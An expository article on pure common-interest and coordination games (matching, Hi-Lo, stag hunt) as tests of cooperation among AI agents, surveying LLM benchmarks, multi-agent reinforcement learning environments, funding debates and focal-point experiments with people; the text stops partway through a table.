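# Pure common-interest games as tests of machine cooperation

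## Games in which all players want the same thing

A pure common-interest game gives every player the same payoff in every outcome. Game theorists also call it a team game. Two people carrying a wardrobe down a staircase come close to playing one, because both want it to arrive in one piece and neither gains if the other stumbles. A team can fail at such a game because someone lacks skill or because the players follow sensible plans that don't fit together, but not because anyone is selfish.

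Many evaluations of cooperation in language models use games in which players' interests partly conflict, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. These games test whether an agent will accept a lower payoff to help others. The questions are whether such evaluations miss failures that pure common-interest games reveal, and which skills each kind of game measures.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and the range of interests

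In its simplest form, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff function that gives every player a number for every combination of actions. The number measures how much the player values the outcome, whether because of money, points in a benchmark or concern for somebody else. A player who is unsure what the others will do can weight each payoff by its probability and compare the expected payoffs of different actions.

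Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, call the pure common-interest game a common-payoff game. They define it as a game in which any two players *i* and *j* receive the same payoff *u* for every combination of actions *a*, so that *u_i*(*a*) = *u_j*(*a*). Two-player zero-sum games are the opposite extreme, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Games between these extremes are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the same scale to classify failures of cooperation. They call a failure miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course on cooperative AI, puts mixed-motive games first, partly because most human dealings are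 mixed-motive.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be a good result, since everyone may be worse off in one equilibrium than in another. When a game has several equilibria, the players must also settle on the same one, a problem called equilibrium selection.

### The matching game and Hi-Lo

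In the tables below, player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column at the same time, without communicating. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| Matching game | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention around this game in 1969. As *Convention for One Thought* (2026) explains, A and B could be the left and right sides of the road. A mismatch is then a collision that neither driver wanted. Neither player is tempted to cause a mismatch, since every cell of the table pays both players the same and neither can profit from failing to match. The obstacle is knowing which option the partner will choose. A player who thinks the partner will choose A with probability *p* expects a payoff of *p* from A and 1 − *p* from B, so when *p* is one half, the two options have equal expected payoffs. Two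 players who guess will match half the time on average, and with *k* options they will match one time in *k*.

Players can improve those odds only with something from outside the table, such as a traffic law, a shared history, or a focal point (an option both choose because it stands out). Lewis's answer was convention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Drivers in the United States keep right because other drivers do, but it would work equally well if they all kept left.

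Some writers, including Shoham and Leyton-Brown, use "pure coordination game" for every game with common payoffs. It helps to reserve the name for a narrower class, which includes the matching game, where several joint plans are equally good and success depends on the players choosing the same one. Players following the same plan may take different actions. If a phone call drops, one person has to call back while the other waits, and if both call, they get a busy signal. This is still a pure coordination game as long as calls are free and neither person cares who calls.

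| Hi-Lo | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hi-Lo differs from the matching game in one respect, which is that one way of matching is better for both players. Aumann and Sorin (1989) open *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* with this table. They point out that Low with Low is an equilibrium, though they grant that playing for 2 looks obvious, because a player who switches to High alone lowers both payoffs from 1 to 0. Repeating the game does not remove this bad equilibrium. Players can therefore fail by mismatching, which earns nothing, or by settling on Low, which earns half of what was available. Either failure comes from a belief about the partner, and that belief has to be fairly pessimistic. High yields 2*p* and Low yields 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the partner plays High, so Low is the better choice only if *p* is below one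 third. Explaining why two rational players should be confident that the other will play High is a long-standing puzzle for the theory.

### When a lone cooperator loses

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt comes from an example of Rousseau's. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs are the same as in Hi-Lo except when the players choose differently, in which case the hare hunter gets 1 and the stag hunter gets 0. Hunting hare is therefore worth 1 whatever the partner does, while hunting stag is worth 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the partner also hunts stag. A player should hunt stag only if *p* is more than one half, compared with one third for the better option in Hi-Lo. Doubt about the partner is enough to make cooperation fail, even if neither hunter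 is greedy or confused about which outcome is best. Either both hunters end up with hares when they would have preferred the stag, or one ends up with nothing.

Games of this type, called assurance games, are often described as common-interest games because they fit Aumann and Sorin's definition, in which a game has common *interests* if one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. The stag hunt meets this definition, but it does not have common *payoffs*, which would require both players to get the same payoff in each cell. A hunter who waits alone for the stag gets 0 while the partner gets 1. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because an agent that picks Hare may have failed to coordinate, or it may have prudently avoided a risk that it would have borne alone. Identical payoffs rule out the second explanation, since no player can protect itself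 at its partner's expense.

| Battle of the Sexes | Film 1 | Film 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Film 1** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Film 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple would rather go to the cinema together than apart. Like drivers, they need to match, but they have different favourite films. Each gets 2 from seeing their own favourite together, 1 from seeing the other's favourite together, and 0 if they are apart. They end up apart if both hold out for their own favourite or both give way. In one equilibrium, each randomises, choosing their own favourite two times in three. They then meet only four times in nine and expect 2/3 each, less than the 1 that even the disappointed partner gets from a shared evening. If they let a coin toss that both can see decide the film, they average 1.5 each.

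Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, distinguish the Battle of the Sexes from pure coordination by whether a partner can exploit an agent's flexibility. An agent in the matching game loses nothing by going along with any plan that works, but in the Battle of the Sexes, a partner who refuses to budge will then get their favourite film every time.

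### Social dilemmas

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which individual gain undermines the group's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known case, the best joint outcome is clearly for both players to cooperate and get 2 each. But defecting gives a player 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so two players who follow their own interest both defect and get 1 each. Any payoffs create the same dilemma as long as defecting alone gives a player more than mutual cooperation, which gives more than mutual defection, which gives more than cooperating alone.

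The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) observes that a player needs to know only their own payoffs to follow this reasoning. They don't have to predict what their partner will do, whereas in the matching game that prediction is the whole difficulty.

The same contrast appears when the players' preferences change. Suppose each player values the sum of the two payoffs. The outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is then worth 4 to both players if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is best whatever the partner does. In the matching game, the same change turns each 1 into a 2, but the drivers still don't know which side to take. Talking helps in the matching game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Hammond and colleagues note that players with the same preferences can coordinate by letting one announce an action and having the rest follow,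 since the leader has no reason to lie. In a single prisoner's dilemma with its original payoffs, a promise to cooperate leaves defection as profitable as before.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of *n* players starts with an endowment *E* and contributes some part of it, *c_i*, to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *m* and divides it equally among all players, whatever each of them put in:

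payoff of player *i* = *E* − *c_i* + (*m*/*n*) × (*c_1* + *c_2* + … + *c_n*)

A player who contributes one unit gets back *m*/*n* units, where *m* is the multiplier and *n* is the number of players. If *m* is between 1 and *n*, the player loses by contributing, but the group gains. With four players, an endowment of 10 each and a multiplier of 2, everyone ends with 20 if all contribute everything and with 10 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15. The group fails when the pot is empty or half-empty, and the obvious cause is free riding.

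Temptation and coordination problems are easiest to tell apart when people play only once. Repetition lets players reward and punish earlier moves, which makes lasting cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Stastny and colleagues caution that some extended social dilemmas allow several incompatible ways of cooperating, but they see little difficulty of that sort in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation has one salient meaning.

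Symmetric payoffs are easy to mistake for identical ones. Let *u_1*(*a*, *b*) and *u_2*(*a*, *b*) be the payoffs to players 1 and 2 when player 1 does *a* and player 2 does *b*. Payoffs are identical if *u_1*(*a*, *b*) = *u_2*(*a*, *b*) for every pair of actions. They are symmetric if *u_1*(*a*, *b*) = *u_2*(*b*, *a*), so that swapping the players' positions changes nothing. The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, but its payoffs are not identical. Hammond and colleagues describe two agents who both want the same prize when only one can win it. Their goals sound alike when put into words, but the agents are rivals. Teammates who win a prize together or not at all do have a common interest. People rarely share goals so completely, since even members of the same football team may care who scores. A developer who sets several AI agents to work on one task can get much closer to fully shared goals.

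### Partners who have never met

Suppose a developer trains two driving programs together in a simulated country without traffic rules, and gives both a reward of 1 whenever they pass each other safely. Soon both programs keep left, or both keep right. The side depends on chance events early in training, so a second developer who repeats the exercise may well get the opposite rule.

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. Cross-play means testing it with partners from a separate training run. In the driving example, every pair scores 1 in self-play. If half of all runs end on the left and half on the right, the average cross-play score is 0.5. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the cross-play score of two trained pairs as the mean score of the two mixed teams, one with the first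 driver from pair 1 and the second from pair 2, the other the reverse. The difference between average self-play and average cross-play scores measures how much agents rely on arbitrary habits from training. In the driving example, it is 0.5.

In two-player zero-sum games, all optimal strategies are interchangeable, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out. A chess program that has learned perfect play from its own games therefore needs no agreement with its opponent. Two drivers who want to avoid a crash do need to agree, because keeping left and keeping right each work perfectly if both drivers do the same, but the drivers can crash if they choose differently.

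Hammond and colleagues created such a clash between language models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time, on American driving practice and another on Indian practice. They described the American practice as yielding to the right for emergency vehicles and the Indian practice as yielding to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Because the researchers wrote the incompatible rules into the training data, the result is better evidence of how much harm a clash can do than of how often clashes arise.

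Zero-shot coordination is the problem of coordinating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They imagine independent designers who may agree on a general learning method but not on particular conventions, and whose agents then meet once, with no time to adapt. If two such agents must choose the same side of a road, and left and right are alike in every respect, no method gives them more than a one-half chance of matching. Often, though, the problem contains a difference that both players can use. Hu and colleagues describe ten levers, of which nine give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9, provided that both players pull the same one. Strangers who aim for the higher reward must choose among nine indistinguishable levers, so their expected reward is about 0.11. The 0.9 lever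 is unique, so both can identify it. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 1 with their training partners and failed entirely with strangers. Other-play shuffles interchangeable labels between the partners during training, and its agents scored 0.9 with both.

Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader problem. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes it as cooperating on the fly with teammates the agent can neither prepare with nor control, and gives the example of a football match among strangers. In the driving example, the ad hoc teammate is a visitor who watches which side of the road the traffic keeps to and does the same. An ad hoc teammate has time to learn, unlike an agent in pure zero-shot coordination, but it has to cope with whatever teammates it meets, including ones that nobody designed to work with strangers.

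Definitions differ on how closely teammates' goals must match. Mirsky and colleagues let teammates pursue private aims that do not conflict with the shared task, and treat zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all rewards are identical. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for such experiments, treats the whole field as fully cooperative. It also adjusts scores because a poor result may be the teammate's fault. For example, if a driver picks a side of the road at random, any partner will pass safely only half the time, so an agent that scores one half with that driver has done as well as possible. *JaxAHT* therefore divides each score by an estimate of the best score any partner could achieve with the same teammate.

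## How much attention these games get, and the case for giving them less

Pure common-interest games get more attention in some fields than in others. People who evaluate language models rarely use them outside a few specialised benchmarks. But researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error to earn more reward, have worked on shared rewards for decades.

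### The games that language models play

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games, mostly from experimental economics. Other recent papers use far fewer games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) uses six, and *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) uses two. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) takes five from an earlier study, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses two to illustrate how models behave strategically.

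| Work | Games | Pure common-interest games |
|---|---|---|
| Affonso | 38, including four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games, two stag hunts and two Battles of the Sexes | 1 to 3 |
| *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* | Dictator, prisoner's dilemma, public goods, ultimatum and two punishment games | 0 |
| Huynh and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma and public goods | 0 |
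| *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* | Dictator, ultimatum, trust, public goods and a one-player gamble | 0 |
| *Agentic Large Language Models* | Prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 0 |

Most of the unfamiliar names in the table belong to games about dividing money. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the trust game, one player passes money to a partner, the experimenter triples it, and the partner decides how much to return. All three measure how a player treats someone whose gain is the player's loss.

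The one clear common-interest game in Affonso's battery is a focal-point game, in which players try to pick the same option. The battery also has a signalling game and a cheap-talk game, where one player sends the other a message. Such games have identical payoffs only if the sender gains nothing by misleading the receiver, so the table gives a range. Even in the category that Affonso labels "coordination", most of the games are not common-interest games. Besides the focal-point game, the category contains the stag hunts, the Battles of the Sexes and matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A model's coordination score therefore depends partly on how it handles risk and rivalry.

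Surveys show the same tendency. In *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the Battle of the Sexes to illustrate how models fail in coordination games. They also list five large benchmarks, including TMGBench, which covers 144 games with two players and two actions each. That set is exhaustive in one sense, because there are exactly 144 such games if each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) explain in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

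Of the 144 two-by-two games with strict rankings, 6 are common-interest games. Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the rows or the columns of a table only relabels the actions, so every game appears four times among the 576, and 576 / 4 = 144. The two players' rankings agree in 24 of the 576 pairs, which gives 24 / 4 = 6 games. In four of those six, the best outcome is the only equilibrium, so the players don't have to choose between equilibria. The other two resemble Hi-Lo. None of the six is the matching game, which needs two equally good outcomes, because a strict ranking has no ties. A benchmark can therefore include every possible strict ranking and still contain no pure coordination game.

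There are exceptions. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests whether copies of one model can coordinate in a single round without communicating, and some of its games are for larger teams. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes an older benchmark, LLM-Coordination, as a test of models in pure coordination scenarios. FAIRGAME, the software that Huynh and colleagues extended, originally ran coordination games as well as prisoner's dilemmas, though their extension uses only social dilemmas. Five works are also a small sample and may not be typical. Still, a reader who wants to know how well a model coordinates will usually have to look beyond the general batteries.

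### Shared rewards in reinforcement learning

The situation is very different for agents that learn from reward. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recorded the test environments used in 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to early 2022. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) appeared in 37 of them. Each SMAC agent controls one unit in a small battle against the computer and sees only what is near that unit, and the whole team shares one reward. The Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of simple tasks such as spreading out to cover landmarks, appeared in 33, although some of its tasks are competitive. Matrix games, which are defined by a payoff table, were third, with 9.

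Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from April to December 2022. SMAC still led by a wide margin, followed by the particle environment. The evidence for later years is less systematic but consistent with this. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write that researchers still test cooperative algorithms mainly on SMAC and a football simulator. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls SMAC a standard testbed, and *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) uses SMAC, its successor SMACv2, and the particle environment.

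Gorsane and colleagues included only papers that deal exclusively with cooperation, so their counts show which tasks researchers in that branch prefer, not how large the branch is. Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, and Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together, are both famous, but neither is among the four most used environments in those counts. They are more influential in the smaller literature on cooperating with unfamiliar partners. *ROTATE* (2025), for instance, notes that Overcooked has become popular in research on ad hoc teamwork.

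In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues looked at a wider body of work and criticized a different imbalance, towards games of pure conflict such as chess and poker. They used keywords to sort papers by type of game, then checked which types other papers cited. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They concluded that reinforcement learning had room for more work on both common-interest and mixed-motive games, and they saw the field already turning towards Hanabi and Overcooked. The worry about too much focus on common interest is older. They recount that Sarit Kraus urged multi-agent researchers in 1997 to study mixed motives as well.

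However, a shared reward does not guarantee a good test of coordination. Papadopoulos and colleagues object that SMAC and the football simulator pit a team against opponents with fixed behaviour, so much of the skill lies in surviving attacks or tackling. They ran well-known algorithms on tasks without opponents, including one where agents must find food on a grid and then all collect it at the same moment. Many algorithms that lead on SMAC did worse than standard methods on these tasks. Singh and colleagues report an even more basic flaw, which SMAC's own developers found. The original battles are so predictable that agents can win by memorising what to do at each step, without responding to their teammates.

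The usual training method also removes the problem of choosing among conventions, because teammates learn together, with access to information about the whole battle, and act on their own only afterwards. As with the two driving programs, one cannot tell from self-play scores how arbitrary their conventions are. Melting Pot, a suite of environments that DeepMind released in 2021, covers a wider range of games and tests agents with partners they did not train with. It includes pure coordination games and a kitchen modelled on Overcooked, as well as stag hunts, prisoner's dilemmas and problems of shared resources.

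These games have therefore been neglected in general test batteries for language models. Reinforcement learning researchers have given shared rewards plenty of attention, but have neglected the narrower problem of coordinating with unfamiliar partners.

### The case for mixed motives

Pure common-interest games may deserve some of their neglect. Dafoe and colleagues expected much research on machine cooperation to assume pure common interest, and argued that other work would be needed alongside it, because problems of trust, deception and commitment arise only when interests differ. One of their examples is a driver waiting for a parked car to pull out. The driver would let the cars behind go past, but not if one of them might take the space. Everyone could gain if the drivers behind could credibly promise not to take it, but they can't. Machines will often act for particular people in situations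 like this, and a machine that serves its owner perfectly will have the same conflicts with others that its owner has. Dafoe and colleagues therefore treat the relation between a person and a fully aligned assistant as an edge case of pure common interest, and consider dealings between parties who each have a claim to consideration to be central to the subject.

They did not ask for less work on common-interest games, and called both classes promising. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, goes further. It says in its curriculum that commercial incentives are more likely to drive progress on fully cooperative tasks, its term for tasks with pure common interest. For example, a company whose warehouse robots block each other loses money and will pay someone to fix them. The same company may see nothing to fix if its purchasing agent drives hard bargains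 at everyone else's expense. The foundation also responds to the objection that developers could simply build friendly agents, arguing that developers have financial reasons to make agents strategic and hard to exploit.

This reasoning affects funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation sets priorities partly by asking, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the foundation told applicants that the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives, so it was "significantly less likely" to rate fully cooperative work highly for impact. It was also unlikely to fund research with commercial value, because such research could attract other funding.

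Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, though it may still be a risk in the near term. They do not expect the same of conflict or of collusion, by which they mean cooperation that outsiders have reason to prevent, such as price-fixing. Those problems come from what the agents are trying to achieve, and greater ability may make them worse. If they are right, the weakness that common-interest games measure will largely go away as systems improve, while the one measured by social dilemmas may grow.

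### Replies

The foundation's argument is about how best to spend a limited research budget, but an evaluator choosing games faces a different decision. Adding a matching game to a battery of 38 takes a few more prompts and would help to interpret the other results. If a model fails to match a partner when both want the same thing, a lack of generosity may not be the only reason it does badly in other games.

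The claim that most interactions are mixed-motive also fits people better than it fits current AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) describes most current cases as teams of agents under a single actor, with systems of many actors only beginning to emerge. Hammond and colleagues think common-interest problems are perhaps most likely to arise when one principal has several agents. They note that this may happen because parts of a task have to be done in different places at once, because the whole task is too complex for one agent, or because the principal wants a spare in case one fails. The balance may shift as agents from different owners meet more often, which is a reason to prepare for mixed motives but does not make today's teams reliable.

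As for the forecast, general ability need not bring the ability to coordinate with strangers. In the matching game, even a very clever player has only a 50% chance of success without a focal point or some knowledge of the partner. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built on the same underlying model may have an advantage here. Systems from different developers may lack that advantage, and the two driving models that blocked an emergency vehicle did so even though each was following a sensible rule.

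Agents that can talk avoid much of this difficulty, but not all of it. Hammond and colleagues point to decisions that leave no time for messages and settings where privacy or cost rules messages out. Agents must also notice that they need to agree on something, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation. And they must mean the same thing by their words, which is harder if each controls its tools through a different interface.

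Commercial incentives are also uneven. A developer that sells a team of agents has a strong reason to make them work well together. It has less reason to make them work well with a competitor's agents, because the competitor would share the benefit, and a customer who finds mixed teams unreliable may buy everything from one supplier. Customers who already use several suppliers will push for compatibility, and companies do sometimes agree on common standards, but a standard for exchanging messages does not settle which agent should do what. The foundation's own funding call says market forces will solve some problems between agents of different actors and leave others unsolved. By that logic, mixed teams with a shared goal could deserve funding even if teams from a single developer do not.

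### What would decide the matter

Part of this dispute is about facts that nobody has yet collected. To learn how often agents with a common goal fail to coordinate, researchers would need incident reports that record what each agent was trying to achieve, who deployed it and how much damage followed. If the records showed that miscoordination is common but does little damage, while conflict is rare but disastrous, people could accept those findings and still disagree about which to study first, because that depends on how much weight they give to the worst cases.

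The forecast about capability is easier to test. Researchers could give successive generations of models the same pure coordination games, pairing each model first with copies of itself and then with other developers' models, both with and without messages. Affonso has compared generations in social dilemmas, where cooperation fell from one OpenAI model to the next and rose among Google's. There is less evidence for common-interest games. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found that larger models were not reliably better at coordinating, which counts somewhat against the forecast, but it paired models only with their own copies and compared sizes, not generations. Hammond and colleagues will have been right if newer models coordinate with other developers' models nearly as well as with copies of themselves, but if scores improve only among copies, the problem will have persisted despite the gain in ability.

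Repeating the same experiment on commercial agents as companies release them would also test the argument from incentives, which predicts that teams of agents from a single developer will improve steadily. It is unclear whether mixed teams will improve at the same pace without outside funding. A persistent gap between the two would show which part of the problem companies are leaving to others.

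## Choosing the same plan: theory and experiments with people

The payoffs of the matching game give neither player a reason to expect the other to choose A rather than B, yet people who play such games match far more often than they would by chance. Economists and philosophers have been trying to explain this since about 1960, and their experiments measure abilities that a prisoner's dilemma does not test.

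### Focal points and conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling tried coordination puzzles on acquaintances and reported the results in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Of 42 people asked to name heads or tails, hoping to match a partner, 36 said heads. Asked where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place, most chose Grand Central Station. Players would have done just as well if both had chosen tails, or the same other meeting place. Schelling argued that players look for a focal point, and that finding one takes imagination and shared experience as well as logic. A visitor who had never heard of Grand Central, for example, might go somewhere else despite reasoning correctly.

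Game theorists have often found this too loose to count as a theory. Sugden and Zamarron Hernandez (2006), in *Finding the key*, defend it as a sound account of how rational players solve coordination problems, though they grant that it is not the kind of deductive system classical game theory presupposes. If they are right, no theorem will show that heads is the correct answer, and a player has to look for a clue that the partner is likely to find too.

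David Lewis studied coordination problems that recur. The solution used last time stands out because it worked, so a precedent can serve as a focal point, and each success strengthens it. Lewis's *Convention* (1969) defines a convention as a regularity in a group's behaviour that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

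A convention also needs terms that every player can apply to their own situation. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, illustrates this with two traffic games. Drivers who meet head-on need to do the same thing, so "keep left" works for both. Drivers who meet at a crossing need to do different things, and if nothing distinguishes their positions, neither "go" nor "stop" works as a general rule. The best a population can do is have half its drivers go and half stop, which gets a random pair through without trouble half the time. A traffic light shows the two drivers different colours, so either "go on green, stop on red" or the reverse succeeds every time.

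### Measuring agreement

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, turned puzzles like Schelling's into a controlled experiment. They put the same questions to two groups. The 88 people in one group simply picked an answer, such as any year or any flower. The 90 in the other tried to give the same answer as a partner, and earned a reward if they did. Wang (2024), in *Coordination*, a set of lecture slides, lists the most common answers:

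| Question | Most common when picking | Most common when coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1971 (8.0%) | 1990 (61.1%) |
| Date | 25 December (5.7%) | 25 December (44.4%) |
| Boy's name | John (9.1%) | John (50.0%) |
| Number | 7 (11.4%) | 1 (40.0%) |
| Colour | Blue (38.6%) | Red (58.9%) |
| Flower | Rose (35.2%) | Rose (66.7%) |

To compare whole sets of answers, Mehta and colleagues used a coordination index, the probability that two different people drawn at random from the group gave the same answer. If *N* people answer and *m_i* of them give answer *i*, then

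coordination index = [*m_1*(*m_1* − 1) + *m_2*(*m_2* − 1) + …] / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Suppose six out of ten people say rose, three say tulip and one says lily. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw two people in order. Both say rose in 6 × 5 = 30 of these draws and both say tulip in 3 × 2 = 6, while the one person who said lily has no match. The index is therefore 36/90, or 0.4. It would be 1 if all ten said rose and 0 if they named ten different flowers. The share of the most common answer is a cruder measure, because it ignores how the remaining people split. If the other four had all said tulip, rose would still have 60% of the answers, but the index would be 0.47.

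The percentages in the table are enough to bound the index for the question about years. Among the coordinators, 55 of 90 wrote 1990, so the index is at least (55 × 54)/(90 × 89), or 0.37. Among the pickers, no year was chosen by more than 7 of 88 people. Whoever is drawn first, at most 6 of the other 87 gave the same answer, so the index is at most 0.07. Trying to match therefore made agreement at least five times as likely.

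Without the pickers for comparison, one could easily overrate some of these results. Over a third of people name a rose when they have no reason to agree with anybody, so part of the coordinators' success with flowers is just shared taste. Copies of a language model may also agree without trying to, so the same caution applies to them.

The most popular answers also changed, from blue and 7 among people who picked freely to red and 1 among people who were trying to match. The people trying to match were therefore not simply reporting their own preferences. They may have been predicting other people's preferences wrongly, or looking for an answer that a sensible pair would settle on, such as the first number. Comparing these two tasks alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the explanations correspond to rival theories of how people coordinate.

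### Why choose High?

The theories are easiest to compare in Hi-Lo, where matching on High gives each player 2, matching on Low gives each 1, and a mismatch gives both nothing. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) cites an experiment in which more than 96% of players coordinated on High. But that choice is hard to justify from the usual assumptions, which are that both players know the payoffs, that each wants the highest payoff for themselves, and that all of this is common knowledge.

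Suppose Ann and Bob are playing. Each has a reason to choose High if they expect the other to choose it. So Ann must ask what Bob expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and she never reaches a fact that settles what to choose. If she starts by assuming that Bob will choose Low, equally valid reasoning leads her to choose Low.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that the prominence of High with High as the best outcome does not by itself give a player a reason to choose High, and Pulford and colleagues agree. Ann cannot bring about that outcome alone, so its prominence gives her a reason to choose High only if she can already count on Bob to act on it, which is what the appeal to prominence was supposed to establish.

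John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) deals with the problem by assuming, as a principle of rationality, that players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Pulford and colleagues object that this describes what people do without explaining why they do it. Harsanyi later abandoned the principle.

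Level-k theories limit the endless chain of reasoning to a finite number of steps. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-1 player in Hi-Lo expects 2 × ½ = 1 from High and 1 × ½ = ½ from Low, and therefore chooses High. A level-2 player expects that and also chooses High. This explains the result, but it requires everyone above level 0 to believe that their partner thinks less deeply than they do, which Pulford and colleagues find implausible.

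Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed changing the question players ask from "What should I do, given what you will probably do?" to "What should we do?" A player who asks the second question, called a team reasoner, compares the joint plans, finds that both choosing High is best for the pair, and chooses High. Team reasoners need some confidence that their partner is reasoning the same way, but they don't have to derive the plan from a prediction of the partner's choice.

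Team reasoning differs from altruism, though the two are easy to confuse. If Ann and Bob each care about the sum of their payoffs, the numbers in Hi-Lo double, as they did in the matching game, and the regress remains. An altruist who reasons as an individual can solve the prisoner's dilemma but not Hi-Lo, while a team reasoner can solve both. Decision theorists normally assume that people choose what is best by their own preferences, given what they believe. Team reasoning works because it skips that step, which is also why critics object to it.

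Pulford and colleagues favour strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which a player acts as though the partner will foresee any choice and give the best reply. The partner would then answer High with High, yielding 2, and Low with Low, yielding 1, so the player chooses High. Players need not believe that anyone can read their minds, because they use this assumption only to work out what to do.

### Risk in the stag hunt

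All of these theories predict High, so the 96% figure is not evidence for one over another. The stag hunt distinguishes them better. In the version below, a lone hare hunter catches 3, but two hare hunters compete for the same animals and catch 2 each.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* and hunting hare is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Stag is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

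Joint stag payoff-dominates joint hare, because both hunters prefer 4 to 2. Harsanyi and Selten defined a second standard, risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two players and two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose option does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Against such a partner, stag is worth 2 on average and hare 2.5, so joint hare is risk-dominant. In the stag hunt introduced earlier, a hare was always worth 1 and a shared stag 2, so the two options did equally well and neither equilibrium was risk-dominant. In Hi-Lo, both standards select the same equilibrium.

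| Way of choosing | Hi-Lo | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
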